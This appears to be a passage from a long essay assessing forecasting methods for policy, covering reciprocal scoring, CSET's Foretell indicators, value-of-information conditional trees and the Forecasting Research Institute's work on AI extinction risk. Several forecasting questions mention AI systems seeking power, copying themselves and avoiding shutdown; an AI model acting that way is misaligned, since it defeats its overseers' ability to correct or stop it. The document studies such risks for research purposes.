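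Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most orders that American authorities imposed. That may be right, but differences in definition also weaken the favourable comparisons. Sharma and colleagues looked at limits on gatherings of more than 30 people and measured how fast the virus spread, while the forecasters considered a limit of 50 and estimated deaths. The later evidence moderately supports the broad ranking of the policies but provides very little information about how many lives each would have saved.

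The forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 (285,000 in the paper's appendix), but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, participants expected about 110,000 deaths and saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

Both teams made this mistake, so reciprocal scoring couldn't penalise it. A participant who correctly forecast 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have been about 100,000 away from a typical median and would have lost money. If each policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, a low baseline makes every policy look less valuable but doesn't change their ranking. But the error would matter a great deal to someone comparing the lives saved by a policy with its cost.

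A survey after the tournament suggests that the pressure to agree was real. Of the 19 people who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and 7 said they sometimes had not. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't. Both are among the failures that Karger and colleagues had anticipated. Seven treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

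The seven forecasters whose forecasts differed from their beliefs reported an average difference of 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. On a forecast of 280,000 deaths, 15% is 42,000, more than the estimated effect of any single policy. Most of this difference would cancel out when comparing policies if a forecaster raised or lowered every forecast by the same proportion, but changing only some forecasts could alter the ranking.

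Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for judging long-range dangers and which measures would reduce them. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge could save a huge number of lives, even if they only improved planning one to five years ahead. That may well be true, but shared mistakes would be harder to find in long-range forecasts. The COVID-19 forecasters' error about 2020 became obvious within months, whereas an equally large error about the risk from AI in 2100 could last for decades, and two teams that agreed would have no reason to suspect it.

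## Turning scenarios into measurable indicators: the Foretell platform

One way to avoid waiting decades for an answer is to ask about developments in the next year or two that would suggest which future is approaching. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this on a pilot platform called Foretell. About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students in relevant fields, registered as forecasters. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method, a simplified version of Tetlock's question clusters.

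### From a scenario to a trade figure

CSET's researchers wrote three scenarios for 2025, varying whether tensions between the United States and China rose or fell and whether the AI industry did well or badly. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes the scenarios in detail.

- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the AI industry declines. The world economy doesn't recover from the pandemic, the American and Chinese economies separate almost completely, and AI researchers depend more on defence money.
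- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms. Technology companies hire remote staff all over the world, and the public becomes much more interested in automation.
- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry booms. Companies want foreign talent and free trade, which brings them into conflict with officials who worry about security.

They left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry. Page and colleagues say experts considered it unlikely. Aiken and Page instead say its most probable cause would be an "AI winter", a long slump in the field, which would make AI matter less to security policy. This second reason is weak here because Foretell was meant to show which futures were likely, and its indicators can't do that for a future left off the list.

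The researchers broke each scenario into "predictors", the near-term trends that would lead to it, and chose one or more metrics for each. For example, rising US-China tension is a predictor of the Domestic & Securitized scenario. Nobody can observe tension directly, so the researchers used four metrics: trade between the two countries, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

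The trade metric is the total value of goods that the two countries sell each other. It was $560 billion in 2019, 15% less than the year before. The researchers projected it forward with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical technique that extends a trend and gives more weight to recent years. The projection for 2021 was $647 billion. They also showed the past figures to the crowd, which forecast $505 billion. To get what they call the trend departure, they divided the gap between the two by the size of the projection's 95% confidence interval, a measure of how uncertain the projection was:

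(505 − 647) / 156 = −0.91.

Dividing by the interval puts dollars, visas and survey answers on one scale, and a gap counts for less if the metric has always been volatile. But it can also make a lasting shock look smaller. In 2019, trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion, so the departure was 1.5. That fall made trade look more volatile, and the interval for 2021 more than doubled. The crowd expected a larger gap in 2021 than in 2019, but the departure was smaller. A policymaker might care just as much about the second year of a trade war as about the first.

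Averaging the four metrics gave a departure of 0.6 for rising tensions. Page and colleagues show that giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would have raised it to 0.8. The table lists all five predictors and the scenarios the crowd's forecasts favoured. A negative number means the crowd expected less than the trend implied.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
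|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US-China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Rising defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Rising commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Rising migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | Not a predictor |
| Growing remote technology workforce | 5.2 | Against | For | Not a predictor |

Page and colleagues tentatively found that the two scenarios with rising tensions and rising defence spending were the most likely. The two were close in likelihood, with commercial investment slightly favouring Tense Economic-Security Balance, and they planned more questions to distinguish between them.

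### How the forecasts turned out

The crowd did fairly well on trade in 2020. CSET reports that the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. The forecast for 2021 was much worse. According to US Census Bureau data, trade that year was a little over $650 billion, very close to the projection and about $150 billion above the crowd's October 2020 forecast.

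The large fall came later. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, total trade fell 29%, from $582.5 billion in 2024 to $414.7 billion in 2025.

In 2021, the Biden administration was keeping most of the tariffs on Chinese goods, and trade was high partly because Americans were buying a lot of goods during the pandemic. An analyst who relied on this metric that year would have wrongly concluded that relations were back to normal. Trade can be a reasonable sign of tension over five years but a misleading one over a single year, which is a problem for a method that uses short-term metrics to learn about longer-term scenarios.

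The crowd also expected more defence spending on AI than occurred. It forecast that the Department of Defense would award $441 million in AI research contracts in the second half of 2020, but the total was $302.8 million, down from $490.5 million in the first half. CSET described this in an archived question as the crowd's biggest miss to that point. A few large contracts can change a half-year total substantially, so the low total may be weak evidence about the department's commitment to AI.

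CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers all 16 metrics that had resolved by March 2021. The crowd's average error was 0.34 on the trend departure scale, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on eight metrics, the projections on three, and five were ties. A second version of the analysis gives the crowd a larger lead, 0.28 against 0.54, but it treats the forecast for defence contracts as nearly correct, which doesn't fit the dollar figures above.

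Much of the crowd's lead came from one question, the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work. On that question, the projection's error was 1.6 and the crowd's was 0.1, a gap that accounts for over 40% of the total difference between them. Forecasters knew that the pandemic had closed offices, which a projection from earlier years couldn't take into account. This is an advantage of asking people, but it doesn't show that they usually beat a trend. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median forecast did not beat a simple trend. CSET also warns that the sample is small and that some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

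By 2025, the world looked most like Tense Economic-Security Balance, with a booming AI industry and a sharp fall in trade with China. The preliminary finding had kept this scenario in the top two, which was a partial success, but two of the forecasts behind it, on trade in 2021 and on defence contracts, were badly wrong. The boom also had a different cause from the one in the scenario. Aiken and Page expected the pandemic to increase interest in driverless cars, robots and health screening, but investors mostly put their money into language models. Foretell had no indicator for the most important change in AI, because none of the metrics in the table measured what AI systems could do.

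### Why divide a story into parts

It would have been simpler to ask the crowd how likely each scenario was. One difficulty is that nobody could have scored the answers, because the scenarios are too loosely worded to resolve. Another is that, as Scoblic and Tetlock warned, added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Aiken and Page list seven predictors for Domestic & Securitized. If each had an 80% chance of coming true, given that the ones before it had, the chance of all seven would be

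0.8⁷ = 0.21.

Each event in the written scenario seems to follow naturally from the last, so a reader could easily judge the whole sequence to be more than 50% likely.

Tetlock found a related effect among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes experiments in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory, but they showed the effect more strongly, apparently because they could imagine a way for almost anything to happen.

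Collins's *Better forecasting* summarises later, more encouraging experiments from the Good Judgment Project, in which participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Both kinds of training improved Brier scores by around 10%. The scenario training had people question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. It also taught them to make sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%, so the results don't contradict the earlier experiments. They suggest that scenarios can help people who also check that their probabilities add up, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from imagining scenarios.

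Forecasters on Foretell could mostly answer questions without considering the scenarios. For example, they could estimate the value of trade in 2021 without knowing which scenario a low figure would support. But the researchers who wrote the Domestic & Securitized scenario also decided that low trade pointed to it, and no crowd checked that decision.

### Do the indicators separate the scenarios?

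A useful indicator is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. Rising tensions and rising defence spending are predictors of two of Foretell's three scenarios, so they can be evidence against the third, Virtually Integrated, but can't help distinguish between the other two.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely. Tensions would have a 90% chance of rising on the way to either of the tense scenarios and a 20% chance on the way to Virtually Integrated. Commercial investment in AI would have a 20% chance of rising on the way to Domestic & Securitized and an 80% chance on the way to either of the others. Assume also that the two developments are independent within each scenario.

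| Evidence so far | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Tensions rise | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Commercial investment rises too | 17% | 15% | 68% |

The second indicator provides almost all the evidence for telling the two tense scenarios apart. More questions about tension would have added very little, however accurate the answers. They could even have misled analysts, because the four tension metrics overlap. A diplomatic crisis might reduce trade and visas and worsen public opinion all at once, and an analyst who treated these as separate pieces of evidence would become too confident.

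Foretell's table doesn't contain the numbers needed for this calculation, because it records only whether a predictor favours a scenario, not how strongly. Page and colleagues therefore didn't calculate a total for each scenario, saying that this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics. Their caution was justified. Adding the departures in favour of each scenario and subtracting those against it puts Virtually Integrated, which the preliminary finding had ruled out, first with 4.3, followed by Tense Economic-Security Balance with 1.0 and Domestic & Securitized with −4.3.

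The reason is remote work, which had a departure of 5.2. Without it, the totals are −0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, which match the published finding. The analysts had good reason to ignore remote work, since the pandemic would have increased it in any of the three futures. But that was their own judgment, and it affected the conclusion more than any of the crowd's other forecasts did.

An average forecast also hides how uncertain the crowd is. The $505 billion average for trade could have meant that everyone expected roughly that amount, or that half expected $600 billion and half expected a collapse to $410 billion. A government would prepare very differently for these two situations. Page and colleagues planned to study the full range of forecasts later in the pilot.

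For its next project, on the relationship between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, CSET asked outside experts to help choose the indicators. According to CSET's *Issue Campaigns*, interviews with these experts produced two measures of the relationship, six factors that would shape it and 19 metrics to forecast. This was an improvement because the researchers no longer had to decide on their own what mattered.

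It also showed that experts can disagree about what an indicator means. CSET's *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* compares people who expected the relationship to improve with people who expected it to stay the same or get worse. None of the second group agreed that a particular change in the technology sector would improve the relationship. A crowd can forecast whether such a change will happen, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't bring the groups closer together if only one sees the change as good news. It could still help by showing them that they should argue about the change's effect instead of its likelihood.

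### Milestones on the way to a good future

Foretell's researchers used scenarios to try to tell which of several futures was coming. In its 2025 AI Pathways project, the Foresight Institute instead described two futures for 2035 that many people would like to see, and asked what it would take to reach them.

In the "Tool AI" pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The hope is that these systems would provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI with less of the danger. In the other pathway, "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups drive progress from the bottom up, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts, including Anthony Aguirre for Tool AI and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum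 blockchain, for d/acc. The experts then commented on drafts.

The Metaculus questions about each pathway's milestones are most informative when the crowd thinks a necessary milestone is unlikely. If a pathway depends on a treaty by 2030 and the crowd gives the treaty a 10% chance, the pathway as written can't be more than 10% likely, however plausible its other steps are. Its supporters would have to make the treaty more likely or find a route that doesn't need one.

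A high probability is less informative. If the crowd is 90% sure that AI will help discover an important drug by 2030, that is compatible with both Tool AI and a world of highly autonomous systems. The best milestones for tracking Tool AI would be ones that are unlikely in other scenarios, such as leading developers choosing to sell less autonomous systems when they could sell more autonomous ones. Even forecasts of those milestones couldn't show that a Tool AI future would be pleasant to live in, or that a government could bring it about by pursuing them.

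The institute's $5,000 prize rewarded the best comments rather than the most accurate forecasts. That makes sense for questions that may not resolve for years, because a good comment can immediately reveal a missing step in a pathway, and the authors can then revise the scenario. But judging comments is subjective, and a persuasive argument for the wrong probability could win. The prize therefore gives readers no extra reason to trust the forecasts.

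### Whether officials used the forecasts

According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government policy decisions, in January 2022. An intelligence and security laboratory at the University of Maryland ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, which had built Foretell's platform. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose website still carries CSET's old blog posts.

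Foretell's survival under new owners shows that someone thought the work was worth paying for, but evidence that officials used the forecasts is harder to find. In its study of the defence department and Silicon Valley, CSET wrote that crowd forecasting "has yet to find a regular home in the policymaker tool kit". It gave two reasons: policymakers often care about big questions that nobody can forecast directly, and they can't tell from a number alone why it matters.

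The US intelligence agencies had earlier paid for the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won, but Paal writes in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that they did not adopt the methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the intelligence community could still benefit from the research it has funded. It proposes that each agency contribute forecasts based on its own information, which would quickly show where agencies agree and disagree.

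Running a tournament need not take much staff time. Paal describes one by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in which 1,375 people answered 240 questions over three years. It took less than half of one researcher's annual work, mostly to write the questions. The questions looked 521 days ahead on average, about four times as far as those of the Good Judgment Project, and the best participants still stood out clearly from the rest. Paal suspects that the time people need to learn and keep using the methods is a greater obstacle, but researchers have hardly studied it. Several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, have tried internal prediction markets, but most organisations that tried them stopped.

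Officials could still be using the forecasts without saying so, for example by reconsidering a plan after reading one. But there is not yet much evidence that these platforms have improved government decisions.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. They argue that decision makers underuse forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a proposed policy would change that figure. They recommend asking conditional questions about different investments, strategies and diplomatic choices. They also say that senior officials will probably have to make forecasting part of planning, since this rarely happens on its own.

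The diagnosis is plausible, and it fits Foretell well. The platform's main output was a judgment about which scenario was approaching, and an official could accept that judgment without learning what to do. The remedy is harder than the review suggests, because a forecast conditional on a policy can differ greatly from the policy's effect. The review also has limited evidence about officials, since it summarises published work and collects no new data on how governments use forecasts. Language models wrote most of the text, and the human authors say they found and corrected false citations and factual errors in the drafts.

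Sarma and colleagues also see indicators as signals to reconsider a plan. For instance, a government that assumes advanced AI is far away could agree to revisit that assumption if AI systems complete software projects that last several weeks, or automate more than half of AI research. But the review warns against letting such thresholds trigger a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argued about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

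Page and colleagues had a similar use in mind for Foretell. Two policymakers might disagree about whether the world is heading for the Domestic & Securitized scenario but agree on what to do if it is. They could watch the metrics and act once enough of them had moved. This works best if they agree in advance on how much movement is enough, because otherwise each will be tempted to read a fall in trade as confirming what they already thought.

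### Forecasts that change the outcome

If officials did start to rely on these forecasts, publishing one could change the event it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law. Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers then adopted the trend as a shared plan, and each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up, which helped make the forecast true.

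Forecasts of AGI could work the same way. A prediction that it will arrive soon may attract money and talent, which would bring AGI closer, or persuade governments to regulate, which could delay it. A prediction that it is decades away may reduce investment or make officials complacent. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI developers often belong to the same social circles, so an optimistic or pessimistic view can reinforce itself.

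Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a serious cyberattack on hospitals has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it pays for better defences. If the crowd publishes a forecast of at least 30%, officials will pay and the true chance will fall to 10%. If the forecast is lower, they will do nothing and the chance will stay at 40%, so no published forecast can be correct.

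Scoring makes this worse. If a 40% forecast prompts the government to act, there will probably be no attack, and the forecast will look too high. A crowd whose warnings are often useful could therefore score worse than one that nobody listens to. Publishing both figures, 40% without the new defences and 10% with them, solves the problem in this example because both reflect the policy's true effect and stay correct whatever officials decide.

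Forecasts that influence policy also give people a reason to manipulate them. Page and colleagues acknowledged that forecasters might submit false numbers to promote a policy they favour, but thought the risk too small to outweigh the possible benefits. That was reasonable for a pilot with little influence on policy. If a forecast of chip sales could trigger export controls, a chip maker would have good reason to skew it by registering a few hundred forecasters of its own.

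## Choosing which questions to ask

Foretell's forecasters predicted the share of remote software jobs very accurately, but this hardly helped analysts tell the scenarios apart. Forecasters' time is limited, so organisers need a way to find informative questions before anyone spends weeks answering them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this for AI. The institute asked experts which events would change their minds about the danger from AI, then measured how much each event would change them.

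### Measuring value of information

The method starts from an "ultimate question" about a distant outcome that people care about. In this study, the question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An indicator question will have an answer much sooner. Its value of information is how much a forecaster expects that answer to change their forecast on the ultimate question.

Consider a forecaster who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5%. An indicator has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", and the forecaster would then raise the risk to 13%. After a "no", the risk must be 3%, because the two branches have to average out to the present forecast:

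0.20 × 13% + 0.80 × 3% = 5%.

The next step is to measure how far each answer moves the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new probability q from an old probability p is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is the improvement that someone who now believes q can expect from saying q instead of p, if their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is. With C for the indicator and U for the ultimate outcome:

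VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

In the example:

- After "yes": 0.13 × ln(0.13 / 0.05) + 0.87 × ln(0.87 / 0.95) = 0.04768
- After "no": 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.05) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.95) = 0.00488
- VOI: 0.20 × 0.04768 + 0.80 × 0.00488 = 0.01344

The result is hard to interpret without comparing it with the most that anyone could learn. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth −0.05 × ln(0.05) − 0.95 × ln(0.95) = 0.1985 to this forecaster. The indicator is worth 0.01344, or 6.8% of that. Using a percentage also makes forecasters comparable, since someone who is already nearly certain has less to learn in absolute terms.

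An event that would almost triple the risk removes less than 7% of the uncertainty because the forecaster probably won't see it, and even if they do, they will still think the catastrophe unlikely. The table compares this indicator with two others for the same forecaster.

| Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 3% | 6.8% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
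| 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |

The second would be terrifying, but it will almost certainly not happen. The third could easily go either way and would hardly matter.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the answer would change a decision, because the formula doesn't include costs or the available choices. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 2%. An official who estimates the risk at 5% should start it without waiting for the indicator. A "yes" would raise the estimate to 13% and a "no" would lower it to 3%, and the programme is worth its cost at either level. If the threshold were 4%, waiting could make sense, because a "no" would show that the programme isn't worth its cost.

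### From interviews to questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then described an event that would raise this probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, which produced a chain of increasingly serious warning signs. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

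A team that included the interviewers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee imagined AI systems locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as if blacklisted, while society responded inadequately. The question based on this answer resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do one of several things, such as cutting 1% of the population off from their assets for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

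That is much easier to resolve, but it leaves out the inadequate response. It also sets some thresholds fairly low. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, in a country of about 67 million people. If fraud-detection software froze accounts on a similar scale for a year, the question might resolve "yes" without anyone having seen the kind of warning the interviewee had in mind.

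Eight superforecasters judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose questions for a longer survey, in which they asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each question. They ended up with careful ratings of 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six experts rating each one.

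The figures below are average shares of the maximum value of information.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the global response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of assets, voting, travel or the like by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
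| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High spending on AI and little progress on safety by 2070 | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% | Not asked |
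| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Restrictions on compute | Platforms | 0.13% | Not asked |
| AI systems buy goods on their own on a large scale by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

### Were the interview questions better?

For the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Interview questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions over the same period (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few questions and raters (p = 0.10).

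The question about AI locking people out averaged 3.55% mainly because one of the eight superforecasters gave it about 25%. This person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5%, and the question would fall from second place to the middle of the list. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one unusual person among eight may represent a real minority in a larger group. That is reasonable, but the ranking of individual questions then deserves very little weight. No difference between any two of them was statistically significant.

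The overall comparison depends less on that one answer. Without it, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still more than six times the platform average of 0.12%.

It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the interviews. The researchers chose most of their 13 questions because people had found them informative in the first round, but they chose the platform questions for their popularity. To check the first round, they also included two interview questions picked at random from those that had scored poorly. The superforecasters gave these two an average of 0.14%, about the same as the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that much of the advantage came from screening a long list for value of information. Screening the 265 AI questions that the researchers had collected from platforms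 might therefore produce good ones at a fraction of the cost.

The interviews did bring up different subjects. Harm caused by AI accounted for about 20% of the topic labels on interview questions, compared with 7% on platform questions. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, accounted for 20% of the labels on interview questions and 12% on platform questions. Platform users write more questions about how quickly AI will advance. One researcher also compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing platform questions and judged that those questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the ideas.

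### Part of a tree

Two warning signs together may change the risk by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. McCaslin and colleagues therefore had seven of the superforecasters consider four highly rated questions at once. The participants estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. These estimates form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at every question and shows a risk at the end of each branch.

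| What forecasters learn | Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.94% |
| Cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible, and AI kills over a million people with an ineffective response | 6.21% |
| Neither of these | About 0.5% |
| Both of these, and the lock-out and power-seeking questions also resolve "yes" | About 10% |
| None of the four | About 0.3% |

The superforecasters gave the scenario in the second row a 2.82% chance. Multiplying this by 6.21% gives 0.18 percentage points, so this unlikely scenario accounts for almost a fifth of the total risk. A government that saw both warnings would have good reason to change its plans. But few officials would need a tree to recognize this after AI had killed a million people, so branches that would show the danger earlier are more useful.

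The starting figure is also sensitive to one forecaster's answer. The superforecasters' average was 0.25% in July 2023. By this survey, in early 2024, one of them had gone from 1% to 4.2%, which alone raises the seven-person average by almost half a percentage point.

None of the four questions is only about a policy. The closest is the question about mass deaths, which resolves "yes" only if an expert panel thinks the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. That question combines a disaster with a failed response, so the tree can't show how much a successful response would help.

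A policy can work well and still have almost no value of information, so the score of only 0.13% for the platform question on compute restrictions doesn't mean the superforecasters thought restrictions would be useless. The licensing law described earlier is an extreme case. It cuts serious harm by a quarter, but selection bias makes the correct forecasts with and without it almost equal. News that the law had passed would have about 0.01% of the maximum value of information. Organisers who used these scores to decide which policies to study would leave the law out.

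Value of information is suited to choosing what to monitor, but choosing a policy requires questions about the policy's effect. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask whether their indicators cause extinction or merely come before it, and they leave comparing policies to a later stage of a forecasting project.

### Can anyone check the scores?

Value of information depends entirely on what forecasters say they would believe later. Nobody can check before 2100 whether 6.21% was the right risk to infer from two warnings, and nobody could check afterward if humans had gone extinct. A question could therefore have a high value of information for a forecaster who is badly wrong about how AI works.

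Part of the claim can be tested sooner. Once the 2030 questions have answers, the researchers could ask the same people for new forecasts to see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted, and so whether they understand their own views. The institute also ran a version of the exercise on baseball games, where the ultimate question has an answer within hours. Such trials could show whether the indicators people call informative improve forecasts.

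The conditional forecasts may be unreliable. Many participants at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can't also give an indicator a 40% chance of occurring and put the risk at 5% if it does, because those two numbers alone imply a risk of at least 2%. The survey software flagged these mistakes and prompted people to revise, but answers that obey the rules may still be guesses.

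The differences between the groups matter just as much when choosing questions. The experts in the survey put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, and they learned most from questions about whether researchers had solved alignment. The superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harm. On three questions, the groups would move in opposite directions. If no aligned and generally capable AI exists by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would conclude that nobody had built a generally capable system at all. If experts come to think that cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible, the superforecasters would roughly double their estimate of the risk from AI, while the experts would slightly reduce theirs. If an AI passed a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030, the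 superforecasters would become slightly more worried and the experts slightly less.

Experts also ranked the platform question about human-level machine intelligence third of the 13 questions they rated. The ninefold advantage of the interview questions comes from eight superforecasters who thought extinction very unlikely, and it might have been much smaller among people who were already worried.

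The researchers also could not guess which questions experts would find informative. In the first round, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well rated questions on their behalf. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' own. A question about AI systems buying goods, picked at random from the rejected half, came second in the experts' ratings. Organisers should therefore probably ask officials directly which questions matter to them.

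### Two groups that stayed apart

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks debating AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine of its 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts, while all 11 concerned participants were experts. The institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

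They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change either side's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and from AI systems that did harm by seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many tests of AI ability were poor cruxes, though they are among the most popular subjects in AI forecasting.

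One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments for such dangers convincing but would respond to a demonstration, and concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without one. Still, one of the top cruxes would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

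An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to do better. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%, a gap of 19.9 percentage points.

| | Chance that evaluators find the dangerous ability | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 0% |

A "yes" would make Ben ten times as worried but widen the gap between him and Alice to 27 points, while a "no" would narrow it to 8. If Alice is right that the chance of a "yes" is 60%, the average gap afterwards will be 0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 8 = 19.4 points, about the same as now. If Ben is right that the chance is 10%, the average will be 9.9 points, and Alice will account for nearly all the movement.

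If the two people had agreed on the chance of a "yes", the question could not have reduced the average gap between them. Each person's forecasts for "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, average out to their present forecast. If both use the same weights, the difference between their forecasts also averages out to the present difference. A good crux therefore needs two people who disagree about the indicator as well as the catastrophe. The actual participants agreed on some very important developments: sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which no question for 2030 can settle.

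The discussion changed participants' forecasts very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said that the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

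The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Someone who expects the danger in four centuries may take it seriously but see little reason to regulate AI this decade.

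The most important result for a government may be that postponing a hard choice until new evidence settles the argument won't help much. On these estimates, about 95% of the disagreement would remain in 2030. Better cruxes may exist, and the institute has invited suggestions, but a policy that makes sense only once the two sides agree could be delayed for a very long time.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

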